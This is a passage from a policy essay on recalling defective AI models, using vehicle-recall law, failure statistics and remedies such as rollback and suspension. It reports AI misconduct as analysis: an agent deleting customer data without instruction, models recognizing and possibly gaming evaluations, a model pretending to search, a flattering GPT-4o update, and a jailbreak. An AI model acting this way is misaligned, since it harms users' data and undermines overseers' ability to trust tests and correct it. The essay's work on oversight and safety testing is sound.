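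The regulator should have to show fewer failures when the cause is known, consistent with NHTSA's approach to software. Not knowing the cause should weaken the regulator's case only when the failures are ambiguous, as the X-car skids were.

### Twelve deletions in 60 million sessions

Suppose a developer replaces its agent for managing company files. The new agent handles 60 million sessions, and in 12 of them, confirmed by logs, it permanently deletes data that nobody told it to delete. The old agent did this three times in 45 million sessions. All 15 incidents involved unrelated customers.

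The new agent's rate is 12 ÷ 60, or 0.20 deletions per million sessions. The old agent's is 3 ÷ 45, or about 0.067, so the new rate is three times as high.

Chance could produce such a gap, and a standard calculation shows how easily. The new agent handled 60 million of the 105 million sessions, or 57%. If the two agents were equally dangerous, each of the 15 deletions would have had a 57% chance of falling to the new one. The probability that 12 or more would do so is the sum, for *k* from 12 to 15, of

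C(15, *k*) × (60/105)^*k* × (45/105)^(15 − *k*)

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* incidents out of 15. The sum is 0.060, or 6%.

Researchers usually require a figure below 5%, so by that convention the difference is not statistically significant. The convention is crude here, since a 13th deletion by the new agent would have brought the figure down to 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is also wide, running from about 0.8, which would make the new agent slightly safer, to about 17.

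The legal test is different, because the government has to show that a defect is more likely than not. The 6% is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the agents were equally safe, not the probability that they are equally safe. A simple Bayesian calculation that treats all possible rates as equally plausible beforehand gives odds of about 23 to 1 that the new agent's true rate is higher.

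The regulator might not need the comparison, because an agent should not delete data without permission, however its predecessor behaved. Twelve permanent data losses at unrelated companies are more than trivial and exceed the proposed starting point of about ten. The failures are also serious, so the regulator could reasonably find a defect if a simple precaution, such as asking for confirmation, would have prevented them. The developer could reply that some customers had given vague instructions like "clean up this drive", but it would have to prove both that they had and that it could not have expected such instructions.

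The developer could argue more persuasively that wrong deletions should be counted only against sessions in which the agent had permission to delete files. An agent without that permission can't delete the wrong ones, just as an inflator that doesn't deploy can't burst. Suppose customers gave the new agent permission in 6% of sessions and the old one in 2%. The new agent then made 12 wrong deletions in 3.6 million such sessions and the old one made three in 0.9 million, which is 3.3 per million for both. The new agent would be no more error-prone than the old one, and customers would be giving it permission to delete files more often. The comparison with the old agent would then no longer be evidence of a defect, though the 12 losses would remain.

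The counts also leave out incidents that nobody noticed or reported. The table shows what the true rates would be if customers had reported only some of the deletions.

| Share reported, new agent | Share reported, old agent | True rate per million, new | True rate per million, old | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.067 | 3 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
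| 20% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.17 | 6 |

Underreporting that affects both agents equally makes the problem look smaller but doesn't change the ratio. But unequal reporting can create or hide a difference. If news coverage made customers just twice as likely to report the new agent's deletions, the 6% would become 38%, and the comparison would be of little use. The X-car film had a similar effect on skidding complaints.

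The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by looking for unreported cases in the logs. Software would have to search every session for deletions, because even a random sample of a million sessions would probably contain no wrongful ones. People could then check the suspicious deletions. Even that would miss some wrongful deletions. When AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, it treated the results as a lower bound.

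### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the developer now runs the new agent through 10,000 test sessions without a wrongful deletion. When *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 10,000 runs, that upper limit is 300 per million, or 1,500 times the rate observed in the field. An agent that wrongfully deleted data at the observed rate would pass the test 99.8% of the time. The developer would need about 15 million runs without a failure to lower the limit to the observed rate of 0.20 per million.

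Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean result should change anyone's mind by comparing its probability under a high failure rate with its probability under a low one. For the two rates in the example, 10,000 clean runs would shift the odds by only about 0.1%, and it would take roughly 17 million to shift them tenfold.

Tests still have value under Kaur's argument. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. Skilled attackers can also learn much more from each attempt than testers can from each prompt on a fixed list. Testers who already suspect that a certain kind of storage system triggers the deletions should therefore concentrate on it.

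Researchers have found ways to predict rare failures from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a set of 1,000 to the riskiest in 100,000. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that no forecast can work if a model's behavior on common inputs is weak evidence of its behavior on rare ones.

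Li and colleagues address types of failure that nobody has yet seen. Their method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new type, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever the developer stops testing. A regulator could use it to examine a company's claim to have tested enough. But the bound does not measure how severe the unseen failure would be, and it is valid only if the test sessions represent real use or differ from it in ways the developer can correct for.

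Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested what may be the most realistic method so far. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% using OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change. In the worst case, they predicted that a model would use a browser as a calculator while pretending to search 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

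Sample size is harder to fix, because a simulation of a million sessions would have only about an 18% chance of including any of the deletions in the example.

### When a model recognizes the test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

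Without prompting, newer models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

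A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model was pretending in 96% of runs. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much it affected the results here. A regulator should therefore give little weight to clean results from tests that the model could recognize, unless the developer shows that recognition does not change the model's behavior. Developers could start by reporting failure rates separately for runs in which the model did and did not appear to suspect a test. With a figure as high as 96%, the runs without apparent suspicion may be too few to be useful, which is a reason to prefer tests built from real conversations. In the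 OpenAI study, signs of test awareness appeared in such simulations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Bad results deserve more weight than clean ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model misbehaved only because it believed that nothing was real, as a developer may argue. The July incident supports them, because the people Mythos 5 targeted did exist. Wrongly deciding that its surroundings are fake makes a model dangerous. But a failure in an artificial test proves only that the model can fail in that way. To prove a defect in the deployed product, the regulator should reproduce the failure with the product's actual safeguards and permissions, or match it to field evidence.

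Field evidence can also improve the tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. The regulator in the example would learn more from recreating the 12 deletions than from another 10,000 ordinary sessions.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

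A regulator cannot wait for field evidence of the worst harms, because the first confirmed failure of a model that helps people make a pathogen could be an epidemic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that good policy should draw on modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) explains why this matters most for biology. Software companies could use a few weeks of early access to Mythos to repair their code, but vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to prepare.

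A large enough harm can seem to justify any order. Suppose a pause costs $200 million and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster if one were coming. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. If an official imagines a $10 trillion disaster, the threshold falls to 0.002%, and nobody can check an estimate that small. The official could then justify the pause by imagining a larger harm instead of presenting evidence.

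Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who want the government to prepare for such threats, share this worry. They doubt that "an arbitrary process with unknown standards, obscure rules, and contested legal authority" would make anyone reliably safer. They also warn that hurried decisions tend to rest on thin evidence, and that officials will act on whatever information reaches them and miss what developers conceal.

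Both arguments are sound, so the law should allow action before harm but demand more than a frightening scenario. For a defect finding without any field failure, the regulator should have to meet four conditions:

1. Independent testers have reproduced the failure on a configuration that people can actually use.
2. The regulator has explained how the failure could lead to a catastrophe, who might plausibly cause it and what else they would need.
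3. The model adds substantially to the help or tools that such people could get elsewhere.
4. The regulator published its standard for this kind of danger before it opened the case.

The third condition could excuse each of several equally dangerous models because the others are no safer. The regulator should be able to address this problem by bringing cases against all of them together. The fourth condition would force the government to prepare in advance, but it should not block a short suspension over a danger that nobody foresaw. Credible evidence on the first two conditions should be enough for such a suspension, since the testers may need the time to finish their work.

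The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have failed as a defect finding on the public evidence, because the government did not explain how Amazon's jailbreak could lead to a catastrophe or show that it enabled much that weaker models could not already do. The order might have qualified as a short suspension of Fable if officials had explained the danger and used the time for further tests. It would have been harder to justify for Mythos, because its approved users hardly needed a jailbreak.

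## What an AI recall would require the developer to do

Once the government has proved a vehicle defect, the manufacturer has to notify owners and offer a free repair, a replacement or a refund. Nobody may sell or lease a new vehicle with an open recall, and the manufacturer reports to NHTSA every quarter on how many vehicles it has repaired. All of these duties have counterparts for AI. But while a carmaker usually has a working repair and struggles to get owners to come in for it, the developer of a hosted model can reach every user at once but may not have a repair that works.

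### Why a third of recalled vehicles go unrepaired

NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports a weighted average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87% for vehicles up to three years old and falls with age, because older cars change hands and their owners stop going to dealers.

Many owners never see the recall letter, which the manufacturer sends by first-class mail. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. Other owners misunderstand or distrust the letter. In the recalls of Takata air bags, which could explode, some owners thought the bags might only fail to inflate, and some suspected a scam. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as the main reason for not getting a repair.

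Letters from state motor vehicle departments, which owners trust more, led to two to three times as many repairs as manufacturers' notices alone. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata air bags, and 99.9% of them were eventually dealt with. NHTSA cannot force American owners to get a repair, but it can order manufacturers to send more notices. NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025) proposed requiring electronic notices as well as letters, under the heading "URGENT SAFETY RECALL".

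The sales ban covers new vehicles and rental companies' cars, but dealers can still sell other used cars with open recalls, and people have died in such cars. An AI law that applied only to the developer would leave a similar gap, because a cloud company with its own copy of the model could keep selling access to the defective version.

### From a warning to permanent withdrawal

The idea of graded remedies for deployed models comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which adapted it from cybersecurity incident response. The researchers proposed limits on who can use a model, how often, with which abilities and for what purposes, with shutdown as the last resort. They reasoned that a developer has less reason to delay acting if it can choose a mild correction.

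Others have built on this. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends that developers set thresholds for corrections in advance and log continuously so they know when they have crossed one. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The milder options in the AI Kill Switch Act follow the same approach, under the name "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in the U.S. House of Representatives text.

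The table below adapts the idea to a recall. The speeds are rough estimates for a hosted model whose developer has prepared in advance.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Speed | Cost to users | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning users | Faults that a careful user can avoid | Hours | Extra checking | People ignore it, or learn from it how to misuse the model |
| Adding a safeguard | A known kind of dangerous request or action | Hours for a new instruction, days or weeks for a classifier | Refusals of some harmless requests | Attackers rephrase the request |
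| Disabling a capability | Faults tied to one function, such as deleting files | Minutes to hours | Loss of that function | The model gets the same result another way |
| Limiting access | Misuse by certain users, or harm that grows with volume | Hours | Slower service, or none for some users | Attackers take over an approved account |
| Retraining | Faults in the model's own behavior | Weeks or months | Unexpected changes in other behavior | The fault returns in situations the training missed |
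| Rollback | Faults that arrived with a recent version | About a day | Loss of the newer version's improvements | The earlier version has the same fault, or a different one |
| Suspension | Urgent dangers, even if nobody knows the cause | Hours | Loss of the service for a time | Users switch to something more dangerous |
| Permanent withdrawal | Faults that nobody can repair | Hours, or months if users get time to prepare | The cost of replacing the model | Copies survive elsewhere |

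The order roughly reflects how much users lose, which is a poor guide to how well or how fast a remedy works. For instance, retraining lets users keep the new model but takes much longer than a rollback. A developer will therefore often need a quick restriction to contain the danger and a slower repair to end it. In the example of the agent that deleted customers' data, the developer could remove the agent's delete permission within the hour. The developer could then restore the permission with a confirmation step, and retrain the model later if necessary.

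A warning alone should rarely be enough. In *Wheels*, GM's letters about overloading did not fulfill its duty to owners, and AI developers will be just as tempted to tell users to be careful.

The developer should propose the remedy because it knows its product best, but the regulator should be able to reject that remedy. In the first X-car recall, GM chose the repair and replaced a valve, although the tests pointed to the brake linings.

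### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

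By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, expecting this to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

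Few vehicle recalls could match that speed or completeness. But this rollback was unusually easy because the previous version was only days out of date and hardly anyone could have built a product around the new one. A rollback to a year-old model would be much more disruptive.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and trusted the users' ratings. If OpenAI had repaired the update and repeated the same tests, good results would have been very little evidence that the repair had worked.

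The correction was also voluntary, so OpenAI alone decided what to fix, when the fix was complete and what to tell people. It published a frank explanation on May 2 and acknowledged that it had not announced the update proactively. A recall law would have required OpenAI to notify the people who had talked to the flawed version, some of whom may have acted on its encouragement.

### Damage that a rollback does not undo

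A new steering arm makes a car safe again, but replacing a model changes only its future behavior. Code that the defective version wrote may still be running in other products, and files that an agent deleted are still gone. The notice therefore has to go to former users as well as current ones. Where the developer has logs, it should search them for affected sessions and tell those customers what to check.

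Agents that store information between tasks are even harder to repair. An agent might save a bad instruction while running the defective version and follow it after the rollback. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that a rollback also cover the agent's memories, summaries, saved skills, permissions and cached plans. Few systems seem ready for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. Ways to reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, were rarer.

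*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing rollback procedures and identifying irreversible actions before letting an agent take them. A recall law could require developers to rehearse a rollback, so that they find out before an emergency whether the old version still works with current tools.

Repairs can also introduce faults. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small language models automatically. In one benchmark, the system added 17 training examples to correct the last two errors, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, which roughly doubled the error rate. The system then discarded the change. This is one result from a small model, but it is a good reason to test a repaired model for faults other than the one that led to the recall.

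### Customers who depend on the model

Developers have found it easy to withdraw new products. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many others relied on them. The researchers expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as businesses built more on them.

They propose agreeing on a fallback with important customers beforehand. A hospital or power company might switch to an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should allow the developer to make corrections, and should relax its uptime guarantee in an emergency so that the developer isn't pressured to restore a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that OpenAI had formal plans for AI safety incidents,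 with escalation thresholds and staff on call. Such plans are useful, but customers also need plans of their own.

A regulator could also let essential customers keep a model that it suspends for everyone else. This makes sense if the danger is misuse by strangers, provided attackers cannot take over the approved accounts. It makes much less sense if the model itself behaves dangerously, because the exemption would keep it running where a failure would do the most harm.

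Many people use a model through another company's product and may not know which model it contains. The developer often cannot contact them, so the law should make each business customer pass the notice on and apply the remedy. The developer would report the recall's completion rate separately for each configuration and reseller. Carmakers give NHTSA a single figure for a whole recall, which makes it hard to see which car models are lagging.

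O'Brien and colleagues suggest credits for individual subscribers and possibly compensation for businesses' losses, but warn that the cost must not deter a developer from acting. A reasonable rule would require refunds for any service that customers paid for and could not use. Contracts and the courts could deal with larger losses, because a developer that was automatically liable for its customers' lost business after every voluntary suspension would wait to be ordered to act.

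### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model the way OpenAI recalled its update. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast that rollback with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could not reverse that release. Users can also switch off any separate safeguards and retrain the model to remove the ones built into it. People have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose.

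The effect of recalling an open-weight model depends on whether users want the fault repaired. Most users will want a corrected version of an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files. But if a model helps people make weapons, those who want that help will keep the old version, and a detailed recall notice would help them identify it.

**Notices.** The developer can post a warning and a corrected version wherever it published the original, but it has no list of the people who run copies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes making fuller use of a model's license and usage policy. A license could, for example, require commercial users to register for safety notices and stop using a recalled version. These terms would help with companies that have lawyers to check compliance, but would do little to stop criminals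 from using the recalled version.

**Removal from hosting sites.** Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but determined ones can use copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. The site would also have to find modified versions under other names. Developers can embed a fingerprint, a hidden signal that identifies a model's descendants, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that these signals are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

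**Duties on large deployers.** Cloud companies run open-weight models for paying customers and control those copies as fully as a developer controls a hosted model. A law could give them a few days to install the correction or stop offering the defective version. This is probably the most useful of the three measures for accidental faults because it protects many users without anyone having to find them, though it doesn't reach copies on private machines.

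The regulator would also be unable to calculate a completion rate because, as with the DTN inflators, nobody knows how many copies exist. It should instead publish the number of known deployments that have installed the fix and state that others remain. Because the remedy after release is so weak, developers have good reason to take more care before it. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer gives people limited access and watches how they use the model before publishing the weights. If a fault appears at that stage, the developer can still recall the model.

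### Orders to delete a model

Permanent withdrawal has a precedent in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to a 2019 case against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete biometric data and the AI tools built with it (Locke Lord, 2024).

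The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, gave the company 90 days to destroy any model it had developed with its users' facial data and required it to confirm the destruction in a statement under penalty of perjury. Everalbum could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why.

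These orders are a better guide to enforcing a deletion than to deciding when one is justified. Their purpose was to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, and a model built on such data may still work well. Everalbum also agreed to its order without admitting the allegations, so no court had to rule on whether deletion was appropriate.

The FTC has since become more cautious about ordering deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures". A settlement with the dating company OkCupid that day did not require any deletion. The FTC also cannot easily order refunds instead, because the Supreme Court has barred it from obtaining them under the provision it used to rely on (Privacy Security Academy, *FTC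 Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*, 2026). An AI recall law should therefore explicitly grant the power to order refunds.

Deleting a model is rarely the right remedy for a safety defect, because it destroys the best evidence of what went wrong. Permanent withdrawal should normally mean that nobody can use the model, but the regulator or a trusted laboratory keeps a sealed copy. The exception would be a model so dangerous that the risk of the copy being stolen outweighs its value as evidence.

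### How a regulator could check the repair

Testers can use a preserved copy of the defective model to check whether their test of the repair can detect the fault. Suppose they recreate the situations in which the agent deleted data and run each version 200 times. If the old version wrongly deletes something in 20 runs and the repaired one in none, the repair has clearly made a difference, and the new failure rate in those situations is probably below 1.5%. If neither version wrongly deletes anything, the test cannot detect the fault, so the result doesn't show that the repair worked. NASA had no such check on its tests of Toyota's throttle, because nobody had a car that was known to have the suspected fault.

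Independent testers should run these comparisons and include situations that the developer has not seen, so that it cannot train the model to pass. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend outside testing before a developer restores a model, and an "extremely high bar" for restoring any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

Only use by customers can confirm that a rare fault has gone, so a regulator that required such proof before allowing any use would never get it. If customers ran 20 million sessions a month with the file-managing agent, it would take about three weeks to reach the 15 million clean sessions needed to show any improvement in its failure rate. Showing that the rate had fallen by 90% would take 150 million sessions, or seven and a half months.

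The model should therefore return to service in stages. Starting with a tenth of the customers would limit the harm if the repair failed, but it would lengthen the three weeks to seven and a half months. For reversible faults, the regulator could reasonably move faster. Throughout this period, the developer should search its logs as it did before the repair and report every change to the model or its safeguards, including any change to the repair itself, such as the one Tesla made to its Autopilot update.

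The regulator should publish the conditions for a return to service when it issues the order. For most defects, five would be enough:

1. The developer has explained what it changed and which configurations have the change.
2. The old version fails the independent tests and the repaired version passes them.
3. Wider tests have found no serious new fault.
4. The developer can detect a recurrence and has rehearsed withdrawing the model again.
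5. Dependent customers have received the notice and have a working fallback.

Once the developer submits evidence that it has met these conditions, the regulator should have a fixed time, perhaps ten days, to restore the model or explain in writing which condition is still unmet. If the fault comes back, as it did when Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, the original recall should reopen.
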